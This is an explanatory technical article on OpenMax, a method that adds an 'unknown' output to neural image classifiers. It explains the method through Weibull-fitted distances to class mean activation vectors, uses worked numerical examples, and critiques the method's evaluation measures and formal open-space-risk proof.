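# OpenMax: estimating the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class

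## Unknown classes and the scores of a neural classifier

OpenMax replaces the last step of a neural network classifier. An ordinary classifier gives every input one of the labels from its training data, even when none of them fits. OpenMax adds an "unknown" output, whose probability depends on how far the input lies from typical examples of the most likely classes. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult of the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs proposed the method in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016.

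A finding from the year before prompted the work on OpenMax. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search to make images that look to a person like television static or abstract patterns. Image classifiers with good test scores still labelled them as familiar objects or handwritten digits, some with 99.99% confidence. Bendale and Boult took these "fooling images" as strong evidence that a cut-off on a network's confidence cannot be used to identify inputs that belong to none of its classes.

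### Logits and softmax

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn the picture into a long list of numbers, its features. The last layer with weights of its own then computes one weighted sum of those features for each class. Each sum is a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For three classes with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first class gets

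P(class 1) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses might give a photograph of a cat the logits 5, 2 and 1. Softmax takes their exponentials, about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by the sum, 158.5, which gives probabilities of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse. If a photograph of a teapot produced the much lower logits 1, −2 and −3, the probabilities would be exactly the same. Subtracting 4 from every logit divides every exponential and their sum by the same number, which cancels. Softmax probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level.

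Softmax also cannot leave any probability unassigned. If the teapot had produced three equal logits, however low, each class would still have received a probability of 1/3, because the probabilities of the three known classes must add up to 1. With a thousand classes, the highest probability could in principle fall to 0.001. The simplest defence, maximum softmax, rejects an input if its highest probability is low, in the hope that unknown inputs will score near that minimum. A closely related method, maximum logit, rejects an input if its highest logit is low. In the example, only maximum logit would separate the cat (5) from the teapot (1). *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the size of the logits carries useful information about unknown inputs, which softmax loses.

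OpenMax measures distances inside the network, often in what papers call the "penultimate layer", but they use that name for two different layers. Bendale and Boult count softmax as the last layer, so their penultimate layer is the one that outputs the logits (FC8 in AlexNet, the image network they tested). Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, mean the layer before that, which outputs the features (FC7 in AlexNet), and they fit OpenMax there, as do van den Bergh and colleagues. *C²T-OpenMax* (2026), a variant that identifies WiFi devices by their radio signals, works on the logits. The names "logit layer" and "feature layer" avoid the ambiguity. A network usually has more features than classes, and then two inputs with quite different features can have identical logits, so an experiment on one layer is only indirect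 evidence about the other.

### Uncertain inputs and unknown ones

A blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog could produce the logits 3, 3 and −1, which give probabilities of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. This input is uncertain because it belongs to a known class but the scores don't determine which one. The teapot belongs to no known class, yet its scores strongly favor one.

A cut-off on the highest probability rejects the blurred photograph but accepts the teapot. In their survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) make the same distinction, noting that classifiers with a reject option for low confidence have a long history but still assume that every test input comes from one of the training classes. Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class, but they still include a cut-off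 on uncertainty in OpenMax. For instance, an unfamiliar kind of shark may produce a pattern of scores similar to a known shark's but weaker, and distance alone might then fail to detect it.

Open-set recognition is the task of naming inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting the rest. Geng and colleagues credit Walter Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of it. The task involves three kinds of class:

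- A known class is one the classifier learned to name.
- An unknown class is absent from training and turns up only at test time.
- A negative class lies outside the known set, but examples of it are available for training or tuning. Some papers call these classes "known unknowns".

Bisgin and colleagues ran three tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the easiest test, the known classes are dog breeds, the negative classes are other four-legged animals, and the unknown classes include devices, vehicles and food.

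Bendale and Boult argue against training an extra "other" class on negative examples because no training set can hold every possible unknown object. Nguyen and colleagues had already tried a version of this approach on networks that read handwritten digits. They put the fooling images into a class of their own and retrained. The new network recognized those images, but a fresh search found others that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. The test is harsh because the search targets whatever weakness remains, which an ordinary photograph of an unknown object does not do. Still, it shows that an "other" class can cover its own examples and little beyond them.

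### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues framed the problem as keeping open space risk small. Open space is the region far from all the training data, and the risk is that an input there gets a known label. Formally, open space risk is the amount of open space that gets a known label divided by all the space that gets one.

In one dimension, suppose the training examples lie between 0 and 10, and everything outside that range counts as open space. A classifier that gives a known label to every point from 0 to 100 has a ratio of 0.9. If the upper boundary moves down to 12, the ratio drops to about 0.17. At 8 the ratio is zero, but the classifier now rejects some of its training examples. Geng and colleagues therefore state the goal as minimizing a weighted sum of open space risk and ordinary error on the training data.

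Softmax handles unknown classes poorly because raising the largest logit while the others stay fixed always raises the probability of that class, however far the input is from the training data. For example, if the logits were 500 for "cat" and 2 and 1 for two other classes, softmax would give "cat" a probability of almost 1, even if no training photograph of a cat had a "cat" logit above 10.

The definition does not specify the space in which to measure distance or which distance measure to use. Bendale and Boult argue for using a layer of the network rather than the pixels, and look for a layer in which unknown and fooling images become outliers. This is reasonable, but it makes any guarantee depend on the network. If the network maps a teapot to the same place as a cat, the teapot is not in open space by this measure, and accepting it does not add to the risk. Van den Bergh and colleagues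 similarly argue that no method applied to a trained network can separate known from unknown inputs where their features overlap.

### The Weibull distribution

To use distances, OpenMax has to decide how large a distance is unusual for a given class. It does so with a Weibull distribution, a family of curves with three adjustable numbers. The cumulative probability, which is the share of draws that fall at or below a distance d, is

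F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 otherwise.

The shift τ is the distance at which the curve starts to rise from zero. The scale λ sets how far the curve stretches, and the cumulative probability at a distance of τ + λ is always about 0.63. The shape κ controls how abruptly the curve rises. With τ = 10, λ = 4 and κ = 2, a distance of 12 gives 0.22, a distance of 14 gives 0.63 and a distance of 18 gives 0.98. With κ = 5, the same distances give 0.03, 0.63 and practically 1, so the curve is close to a step at 14.

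The choice of this family comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in samples. Its central theorem is roughly the equivalent for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. If the distribution of the largest of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a non-trivial limit as the number of draws grows, that limit belongs to one of three families, whatever the original distribution was. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) sorts these families by the tail of the original distribution. An exponential tail leads to the Gumbel family, a heavy tail to the Fréchet, and a tail with an upper bound to the Weibull. If the distances between a class's training examples and their average have an upper bound, the Weibull is the natural candidate for the largest of them.

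The theorem does not fully justify OpenMax's use of the Weibull distribution, though. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018) gives the limit for a bounded maximum as a *reversed* Weibull, which has an upper bound, whereas the formula above has a lower bound at τ and no upper bound. The paper also criticizes a related method, the Extreme Value Machine, for fitting its curve to the k largest values of a single sample. The theorem about maxima does not cover that case. It is covered by a second theorem, about all values above a high threshold, whose limit is a different family, the generalized Pareto distribution. OpenMax also fits its curve to a fixed number of the largest distances in each class, so the objection seems to apply to it too. The Weibull is a flexible curve that may well fit the data, but it has less theoretical support than its name suggests.

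### Measures of success

The simplest measure is closed-set accuracy, the share of known inputs that get the right label when the system rejects nothing. It leaves out unknown inputs.

Bendale and Boult report the F-measure, which in its usual balanced form is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). They count a known image with the right label as a true positive (TP), a known image with a wrong label as a false positive (FP), and an unknown or fooling image with a known label as a false negative (FN). Most readers would expect the last two names to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula adds the two counts. Suppose 70 of 100 known images get the right label and 30 a wrong one, and 20 unknown images get a known label. The F-measure is then 140/190, or 0.74. Bendale and Boult prefer the F-measure to plain accuracy because it leaves out correct rejections of unknown images. It still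 depends on the make-up of the test set. If there were three times as many unknown images and the same classifier had the same error rate on them, 60 would get a known label and the F-measure would fall to 0.61.

AUROC is the probability that a random known input gets a higher acceptance score than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It does not measure whether the known input is classified correctly. On the hardest of their three tests, Bisgin and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees a negative example. With maximum softmax as the score, the method raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.91 when the inputs to be rejected were new images from the negative classes used in training. When they came from classes absent from training, it raised AUROC only from 0.80 to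 0.83, so a good result on negative classes is a poor predictor of the result on unknown ones.

The correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate more closely matches how someone would run such a system. The threshold is set to accept a chosen share of unknown inputs, say 1%, and the measure is the share of known inputs that score above the threshold and are classified correctly. When the chosen share is 100%, the measure equals closed-set accuracy.

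One method can score better on AUROC while another scores better on this last measure. Suppose two methods each rank the same inputs by acceptance score, and that five of the inputs are known, all with the right label, and ten are unknown.

| Method | Order, from highest score to lowest | AUROC | Correct classification rate at 10% false positives | The same at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 known, 10 unknown, 2 known | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
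| B | 2 unknown, 5 known, 8 unknown | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |

Method B separates the two groups better overall, but it puts two unknown inputs at the top of its list. A user therefore gets the method's full benefit if they can tolerate two mistakes in ten, but no benefit if they can tolerate only one.

The same thing happens in real tests. On the hardest ImageNet test of van den Bergh and colleagues, with ordinary training, maximum logit had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax (87.7% against 86.4%) but a lower correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 1% (14.6% against 21.4%). Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set work because it ranked maximum logit first on all three of their tests, and the correct classification rates did not support that ranking. All four of them also worked on the later paper with van den Bergh, which keeps AUROC as a supplementary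 measure of separation alone.

The stricter measure cannot be computed for some methods. They give so many inputs a probability indistinguishable from 1 that no threshold accepts as few as one unknown input in a thousand, so the comparison at that level has no results for them.

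## How OpenMax computes the probability of an unknown class

OpenMax works on a trained classifier without changing its weights. In the fitting stage, which runs once, it builds a statistical model of each known class. In the testing stage, it uses those models to revise each new input's logits before softmax.

### Fitting a model of each class

The fitting stage needs only the trained network and its training data. For each known class, the steps are:

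1. Run the training examples of the class through the network and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. Average their activation vectors. The result is the mean activation vector (MAV) of the class.
3. Measure the distance from each of these examples to the MAV.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances. The number η is the tail size.

An activation vector contains an input's logits for every class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the mean activation vector (MAV) for hammerhead sharks has 1,000 entries, including the average logits that hammerhead photographs produce for "great white shark" and "baseball". In an example from the code that Bendale and Boult released, AlexNet correctly classified 1,224 of a class's 1,300 training images. The MAV is the average over those 1,224 images, and the Weibull fit uses the 20 largest distances from it. Because AlexNet processes ten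 crops of each image, each class actually has ten MAVs and ten Weibull curves.

The distance is a weighted combination of Euclidean distance, which is the length of the straight line between two points, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The cosine distance between the logits (10, 6, 2, 1) and (100, 60, 20, 10) is zero, so with cosine distance alone, an input far from all the training data could look typical.

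Each class needs its own curve because some classes are more spread out than others. If the cat examples all lie within 5 of their average and the truck examples within 15 of theirs, a distance of 10 is extreme for a cat and ordinary for a truck. Bendale and Boult used a single maximum distance for all classes in earlier work, but a separate training step had put those distances on a common scale, which logits don't have.

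Using only correctly classified examples makes the fitting stage match the testing stage. OpenMax measures how typical a new input is of the classes that rank highest for it, and the examples used for fitting are those for which the right class ranked highest. Including misclassified examples could also badly distort the curve. A cat photograph that the network labels as a dog is probably far from the average cat, so its distance would tend to be among the few large ones that determine the curve. The class in the released example has 76 misclassified images, which could more than fill a tail of 20 distances.

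### Why OpenMax compares logits

The cat and the teapot from the earlier softmax example have identical probabilities, so the distance between their probabilities is zero, but their logits, (5, 2, 1) and (1, −2, −3), are about 6.9 apart. Bendale and Boult also consider it meaningless to fit an extreme-value distribution directly to the probabilities, because softmax is designed to rescale its outputs to follow a particular distribution.

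Bendale and Boult compare whole vectors of logits instead of looking at each class's logit separately, partly because related classes tend to activate together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually produces a high logit for "hammerhead shark", fairly high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult hypothesize that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of logits, which they summarize with the class's mean activation vector (MAV).

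Fooling images tend not to fit the pattern, because the search that produces them raises the score of one target class without reproducing the usual scores of related classes. The search can also raise the target's probability by lowering the other logits, which shrinks the denominator of softmax. In an example from Bendale and Boult, the probability of "hammerhead shark" for a real hammerhead is almost the same under softmax (0.57) and OpenMax (0.58), but for a fooling image it falls from 0.98 under softmax to 0.00 under OpenMax. To get past OpenMax, a fooling image would also need suitable relative scores for the other 999 classes.

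These images are hand-picked, and the evidence so far for consistent patterns comes from inspecting the activation vectors of a few classes. A single average may also summarize a varied class poorly. Bendale and Boult mention that a baseball on a desk and one leaving a pitcher's hand may activate different related classes. They chose one MAV per class for simplicity and suggest several per class as future work. But they also argue that a network that recognizes sharks from any angle should produce similar logits for all those angles, even if the photographs look very different.

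Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*. Training encourages the logits to identify the right class, but not to preserve other information about the image. An unknown object could therefore have unusual features that the logits don't capture.

### The outlier score

For a new input, OpenMax measures the distance d to the MAV of a class and looks up the cumulative probability of that class's Weibull curve at d. This probability is the outlier score w, which is near 0 for a typical distance and near 1 for a very large one.

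The probability that an input belongs to an unknown class depends on how common unknown inputs are and where they lie. Fitting uses no information about either, so the score is not that probability. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), a paper on recognizing places from sound, interprets the curve as a distribution for the largest possible distance within the class, so that w is the probability that this maximum is smaller than d.

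The curve describes only the largest distances, so if it fits well, w is roughly the share of those distances that are smaller than d. With a tail of 20 from 1,224 examples, a score of 0.5 means about 10 training examples, or 0.8% of the class, lie farther out than the new input. At a score of 0.9, only about two do. The great majority of training examples lie closer in than any in the tail and get scores near zero.

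The tail size η therefore controls how early the score starts to rise. A larger η includes less extreme distances in the fit, so the same input gets a higher score and OpenMax rejects more inputs, both unknown and known. As Geng and colleagues point out, extreme value theory provides no principled way to choose η. Bendale and Boult tried several values and chose 20 for every ImageNet class. *VAEMax* (2024), a variant that detects attacks in network traffic, sets η to 5% of the examples in a class, with a minimum of 10, and reports that this worked better than a fixed number. For the class with 1,224 examples, this rule would put 61 distances in the tail.

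### Revising the logits

An obvious way to use the outlier score would be to reject any input whose score for the top class exceeds some limit. Bendale and Boult considered this and decided against it because the right limit depends on unknown inputs that nobody has yet seen. OpenMax instead lets the score reduce the logits gradually. The testing stage has six steps:

1. Rank the K known classes by their logits, so that z₁ is the highest.
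2. For each of the top α classes, measure the distance from the input to the MAV and find the outlier score wᵢ.
3. Calculate a revision weight for each of these classes, ωᵢ = 1 − rᵢwᵢ, where rᵢ = (α + 1 − i)/α. All other classes have a weight of 1.
4. Multiply each logit by its revision weight.
5. Add up the activation that this removed, (1 − ω₁)z₁ + (1 − ω₂)z₂ + …, and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
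6. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below the threshold ε.

This version of the revision weight follows the paper's written description, but the formula printed in the paper has a different rank factor and Weibull term. *OpenClinicalAI* (2021), which adapts OpenMax to medical diagnosis, uses the outlier score itself in the weight, as this version does.

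Yoshihashi and colleagues describe the revision weight as the belief that the input belongs to the class. If the top class has an outlier score of 0, its weight is 1 and its logit is unchanged. If the score is 1, the weight is 0 and the whole logit moves to the unknown class. The sum of the logits stays constant, and the unknown class gets a logit without any training examples.

Bendale and Boult take ten crops of each image and run the calculation, including softmax, separately on each crop. They then average the ten sets of probabilities and compare the highest average with ε.

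### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has four known classes, cat, truck, dog and ship, and gives an input the logits 10, 6, 2 and 1. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.98. But suppose the average logits for real cats, which form the MAV for "cat", are 10, 2, 5 and 1, because cats resemble dogs more than trucks. The input's "cat" logit is average, but its "truck" logit is 4 above average and its "dog" logit is 3 below. Its Euclidean distance from the MAV is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

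If the Weibull curve for cats has τ = 2, λ = 2 and κ = 2, the outlier score is 1 − exp(−(3/2)²), or about 0.9. Suppose the truck examples vary much more, so the input's outlier score for "truck" is only 0.4. With α = 2, the rank factors are 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for "truck", so the revision weights are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Outlier score | Revision weight | Revised logit | OpenMax probability |
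|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.982 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Truck | 6 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.004 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.0003 | none | 1 | 2 | 0.0003 |
| Ship | 1 | 0.0001 | none | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | none | 10.2 | 0.995 |

The revision subtracts 9 from the "cat" logit and 1.2 from the "truck" logit, so the unknown activation is 10.2. Its exponential is about 26,900, while the exponentials of the four revised logits add up to 134. OpenMax therefore gives the unknown class a probability of about 0.995 and rejects the input.

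The same logits can belong to a typical input in a different classifier. Suppose that classifier's second class is "dog" and its third is "truck", and that ordinary cats produce logits close to 10, 6, 2 and 1. The outlier scores might then be 0.05 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". Within a single classifier, the same logits always get the same outlier scores, because OpenMax calculates distances from the logits.

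| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Outlier score | Revision weight | Revised logit | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.982 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.995 |
| Dog | 6 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.002 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.0003 | none | 1 | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Ship | 1 | 0.0001 | none | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | none | 3.2 | 0.002 |

OpenMax accepts this input as a cat with probability 0.995, compared with 0.98 under softmax. The probability rose because the "cat" logit fell by only 0.5, while the main competing logit fell by 2.7.

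The example works partly because the highest logits are well above zero. Suppose every logit of the cat-and-truck classifier were 10 lower, for training and test inputs alike. The softmax probabilities, the Euclidean distances and any outlier scores based on those distances would not change. But the outlier's logits would now be 0, −4, −8 and −9. Multiplying 0 by 0.1 leaves it at 0, and multiplying −4 by 0.8 raises it to −3.2. The unknown activation would be −0.8, and OpenMax would call the input a cat with a probability of 0.67, against 0.30 for unknown. The training objective of an ordinary softmax classifier depends only on its probabilities, so it does not directly fix the level of the logits, even though OpenMax's result depends on that level.

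### Runners-up and the choice of α

The parameter α sets how many of the top classes can lose activation. When α is 1, OpenMax revises only the top class's activation. With a larger α, it also uses the input's distance from the runners-up, which can matter when several classes have similar logits.

Outlier scores are less reliable for lower-ranked classes, though, because each class's Weibull curve is fitted to examples for which that class ranked first. Bendale and Boult expect the scores to be meaningful only for a few top ranks. They mention fitting separate curves for different ranks as a possible extension, but OpenMax uses one curve per class and discounts the score by rank. With α = 10, the value they chose for ImageNet, the rank factor falls from 1 for the top class to 0.9 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. The rank factor is not derived from extreme value theory, and Yoshihashi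 and colleagues call it a "heuristic calibrator".

The discount also limits a side effect of adding up the removed activation. A cat photograph should be far from the average dog, so a high outlier score for "dog" isn't evidence that the photograph belongs to an unknown class, but OpenMax still adds the activation it removes from "dog" to the unknown class. In the typical input above, 2.7 of the 3.2 units of unknown activation came from the runner-up.

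With more classes, this can be enough to reject a typical input. Suppose the logits are 10, 8, 7 and 6, α is 4, and the outlier scores are 0.05 for the top class and 1 for the others. The top logit falls by 0.5 to 9.5, and the others fall by 6, 3.5 and 1.5. These reductions add up to an unknown activation of 11.5, so OpenMax rejects the input with an unknown probability of 0.88. Without the discount, the unknown activation would be 21.5.

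This partly conflicts with the idea that related classes activate together, because a photograph that strongly activates many related classes has more activation to lose. The problem is smaller if the related classes also have low outlier scores. For example, a hammerhead may be close enough to the average great white shark to lose little activation for that class. *VAEMax* adds an attenuation rate parameter at the testing stage and reports that without it the model classified all traffic as unknown attacks. One possible cause is the activation moved from runner-up classes to the unknown class.

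### The rejection threshold and tuning

The threshold ε is meant for inputs that lie fairly close to a MAV but activate every class weakly, like the unfamiliar shark mentioned earlier. Bendale and Boult add that this can also happen when an object is too small in the picture for the network to distinguish well.

In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, the network labels a photograph of rocks as a baseball. OpenMax raises the probability of "baseball" from 0.15 under softmax to 0.17, but any ε above 0.17 would still reject the label. The same test can reject inputs that are merely ambiguous, such as the blurred photograph of a cat or a dog. The *Models module* of torchosr, a Python library for open-set recognition, sets ε to 0.5 by default, so the winning class must have at least half of the total probability.

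Bendale and Boult propose tuning the three parameters η, α and ε with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest F-measure on a set of training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes. They did not use fooling images to choose the threshold. They say the tuning is meant to set the overall sensitivity, since no experiment can optimize a threshold for every possible unknown input.

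Fitting the Weibull distributions therefore needs no negative examples, but choosing the parameters this way does. A comparison with maximum softmax has to tune both methods on the same examples. Otherwise, part of any improvement may come from a better choice of threshold rather than from the revised logits.

### Changes in the order of the known classes

OpenMax multiplies each logit by its own weight, so the class with the second-highest logit can end up above the class with the highest. This happened to the outlier in the worked example, where "truck" scored higher than "cat" after the weighting (4.8 against 1), but the unknown class scored higher still.

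OpenMax can choose a different known class from softmax instead of rejecting the input. Suppose the logits are 6 for "police van", 5.5 for "ambulance", and 1 and 0 for two other classes. Softmax chooses "police van" with a probability of 0.62. If α is 2 and the outlier scores are 0.3 for "police van" and 0 for "ambulance", the "police van" logit falls to 4.2 and the "ambulance" logit stays at 5.5. The unknown activation is 1.8, so OpenMax classifies the input as an ambulance with a probability of 0.76.

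Bendale and Boult report a real error of this kind. Softmax correctly labelled a photograph as a police van with probability 0.65, but OpenMax changed the label to "ambulance" with probability 0.45. In another of their examples, an image officially labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep. The input was an outlier for "agama", and "jeep" had the highest OpenMax probability, 0.26. When Bendale and Boult cropped the image around each object, OpenMax accepted one crop as a jeep and the other as an agama. The changed label officially counted as an error, but it also drew attention to an image containing two objects.

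The other methods that van den Bergh and colleagues tested on trained networks, including maximum softmax and maximum logit, keep the network's choice of known class and decide only whether to accept it, so they all have the same closed-set accuracy for a given network. OpenMax can change the chosen class, so its closed-set accuracy can differ. A change in its overall results may therefore come from relabelled known inputs as well as from better rejection of unknown ones.

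### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

OpenMax cannot reject an input whose logits match those of a known class. If an unfamiliar animal produced the logits 10, 6, 2 and 1, which are typical of cats in this classifier, OpenMax would perform the same calculation as for a real cat and reach the same final probability of 0.995.

Bendale and Boult give the example of a photograph of a subway train, which was not among the known classes. Softmax labelled it a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax gave the same wrong label a probability of 0.64. The probability can rise like this when the revision lowers the activations of the runners-up more than that of the leading class. A threshold of 0.6 would reject the photograph under softmax but accept it under OpenMax. This is an exception to the paper's claim that, at a fixed threshold, OpenMax rejects more inputs than softmax if they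 have even a small chance of being unknown.

They conclude that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, which they say is why it rejects fooling images much better than photographs of unknown objects. Bisgin and colleagues describe a similar pattern for anomaly detection methods in general, which usually work well when the unknown inputs are far from the known classes and typically fail when the two are similar. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019), co-written by one of the inventors of OpenMax, describes the techniques of the time as "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

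Changing the parameters is only of limited help, because a larger η could raise the subway train's outlier score but would also raise the score of an unusual streetcar at the same distance from the MAV.

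## The formal proof and what it covers

Bendale and Boult support OpenMax with a formal argument as well as experiments. In Theorem 1, they claim that a deep network with OpenMax in place of softmax is an open-set recognition function, meaning that it manages open space risk. They argue that a threshold on the OpenMax probability of the unknown class can limit this risk, with distance measured between activation vectors. The proof is four sentences long because most of the argument is in two earlier papers.

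### Compact abating probability

Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced the central concept, the compact abating probability, in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). It is a class-membership probability that falls ("abates") as the input moves away from the class's training data. It is called "compact" because, with a suitable cut-off, only a bounded region near the data keeps the class's label.

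An earlier method of Scheirer's, the 1-vs-Set machine, placed two parallel planes around a class and assigned everything between them to that class. Geng and colleagues point out that the space between the planes is unbounded, so some open space risk remains. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) notes that a model whose probability falls in open space can still accept unknown inputs if that probability stays above zero there.

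The 2014 paper also defined open space more precisely, and *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reproduces the definition. A small ball of fixed radius surrounds each training example, and one large ball surrounds all the examples. Open space is the part of the large ball outside the small ones.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) gives one model that fits the concept and one that doesn't. The second is a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average and applies softmax to the distances. Suppose two class averages lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and each class's score is minus half the distance to its average. The classifier gives an input at 0 a probability of 0.993 of belonging to the first class. An input at −100 is 100 from one average and 110 from the other, so the difference between the scores is the same, and the probability stays at 0.993 however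 much farther the input moves in that direction.

Their alternative, Nearest Non-Outlier, uses a score proportional to 1 − d/L, where d is the distance to the class average and L is a fixed limit. With L = 5, the score is 1 at the average and 0.2 at a distance of 4. It is negative for an input at −100, so the method rejects that input. In an ImageNet experiment with hand-designed image features, a threshold on the softmax probability barely improved the nearest-average classifier, and Nearest Non-Outlier did significantly better.

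### The steps of the proof

The argument for OpenMax runs as follows:

1. The Weibull cumulative probability rises with an input's distance from a class's MAV.
2. The belief that the input belongs to the class therefore falls with distance, which provides the basis for a compact abating probability.
3. OpenMax combines these beliefs through what Bendale and Boult call a "weighted monotonic transformation".
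4. By two theorems from *Towards Open World Recognition*, a threshold on the result manages open space risk.

In the second step of the proof, 1 − ω decreases with distance. This follows from the formula printed in the paper, but in the version described earlier, the revision weight ω decreases instead. The step makes sense if ω is the belief in the known class, as Yoshihashi and colleagues present it.

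The first borrowed theorem covers weighted sums of compact abating probabilities, with fixed weights between 0 and 1. For any chosen level of open space risk, including zero, some threshold on the sum keeps the risk within that level. To prove this, Bendale and Boult start from the 2014 result that each model, with a strict enough cut-off, gives its label only in a bounded region with no open space risk. A sum of non-negative terms can be positive only where at least one term is positive. The combined label is therefore confined to the union of those regions, which is bounded because there are finitely many of them.

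The second borrowed theorem concerns linear transformations, such as rotating the space or projecting it onto fewer dimensions. A model that manages open space risk in the transformed space also manages it in the original space.

### The zero point of the logits

Bendale and Boult warned that their theorems are "not a license to claim that algorithms, with rejection, manage open space risk". The third step is a problem for OpenMax because its unknown activation multiplies the outlier scores by logits as well as by rank factors. Unlike the fixed weights in the theorem on sums, logits change with the input, can be far above 1 and can be negative. Bendale and Boult remark that the theorem extends to monotonic transformations, but a higher outlier score raises the unknown activation if the class's logit is positive and lowers it if the logit is negative.

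This is why lowering every logit by 10 made OpenMax accept the cat-and-truck outlier as a cat, even though the outlier's softmax probabilities and outlier scores stayed the same. The table repeats that calculation for other shifts, with the same revision weights of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.8 for "truck".

| Subtracted from every logit | Highest logit | Revised "cat" logit | Unknown activation | Unknown probability | Result |
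|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10.2 | 0.995 | Rejected |
| 4.75 | 5.25 | 0.53 | 4.98 | 0.97 | Rejected |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.53 | Rejected |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.30 | Cat (0.67) |
| 20 | −10 | −1 | −11.8 | 0.00002 | Cat (0.9999) |

In the last row, a revision weight of 0.1 raises the "cat" logit from −10 to −1, so the step that should lower an outlier's score raises it. OpenMax also adds the negative amounts to the unknown class's logit. OpenMax needs a meaningful zero point because it multiplies logits, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them.

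A negative runner-up logit can also weaken a rejection when the top logit is positive. Suppose the top two logits are 3 and −4, with outlier scores of 0.9 and 1. With α = 1, the unknown activation is 2.7. With α = 2, OpenMax also adds half of −4, so the input's distance from the runner-up class lowers the unknown activation to 0.7.

The accepted region can even be unbounded. For example, the original classifier, whose average cat has the logits 10, 2, 5 and 1, could give an input the logits −1000, −1004, −1008 and −1009. The input is extremely far from every MAV, so its outlier scores for "cat" and "truck" are practically 1. The revised "cat" logit is then 0, the revised "truck" logit is −502, and the unknown activation is −1502. OpenMax gives "cat" a probability of almost 1, which rises further as the logits fall. No threshold above zero on the unknown probability excludes all such inputs,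 so Theorem 1 does not hold if logits can have any size and sign.

Training with softmax can still leave the logits with an awkward zero point. *Beyond Softmax* (2025), a paper on visual explanations of image classifiers, points out that adding the same constant to all of one feature's class weights shifts every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The size of the shift depends on the feature's value, so it can vary between inputs and also change the distances between activation vectors. Two networks can therefore have identical softmax probabilities for every input and still give different OpenMax results.

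In practice, the problem is probably much milder than in these examples. The gradients of the softmax loss sum to zero across the classes, so they cannot change the classes' average output weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls this average toward zero. Each input's logits then tend to average about zero, which makes the highest one positive.

This condition is enough to repair the theorem if α is at least 2 and the distance is Euclidean. Far from all the MAVs, every outlier score that OpenMax uses approaches 1. The rank factors give the most weight to the highest logits, so if the logits average zero, their weighted sum is positive and eventually exceeds every revised logit. OpenMax then rejects every input that is far enough out. A user can enforce the condition by subtracting each input's average logit from its logits before fitting and testing, which doesn't affect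 softmax. The logits in the second row of the table average zero, and the unknown class easily has the highest probability there.

### Why cosine distance falls outside the proof

The proof also requires a distance that keeps growing as an input moves away. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, and it depends only on angle, not on the size of the logits. Bendale and Boult acknowledge in their supplement that it therefore lacks the compact abating property.

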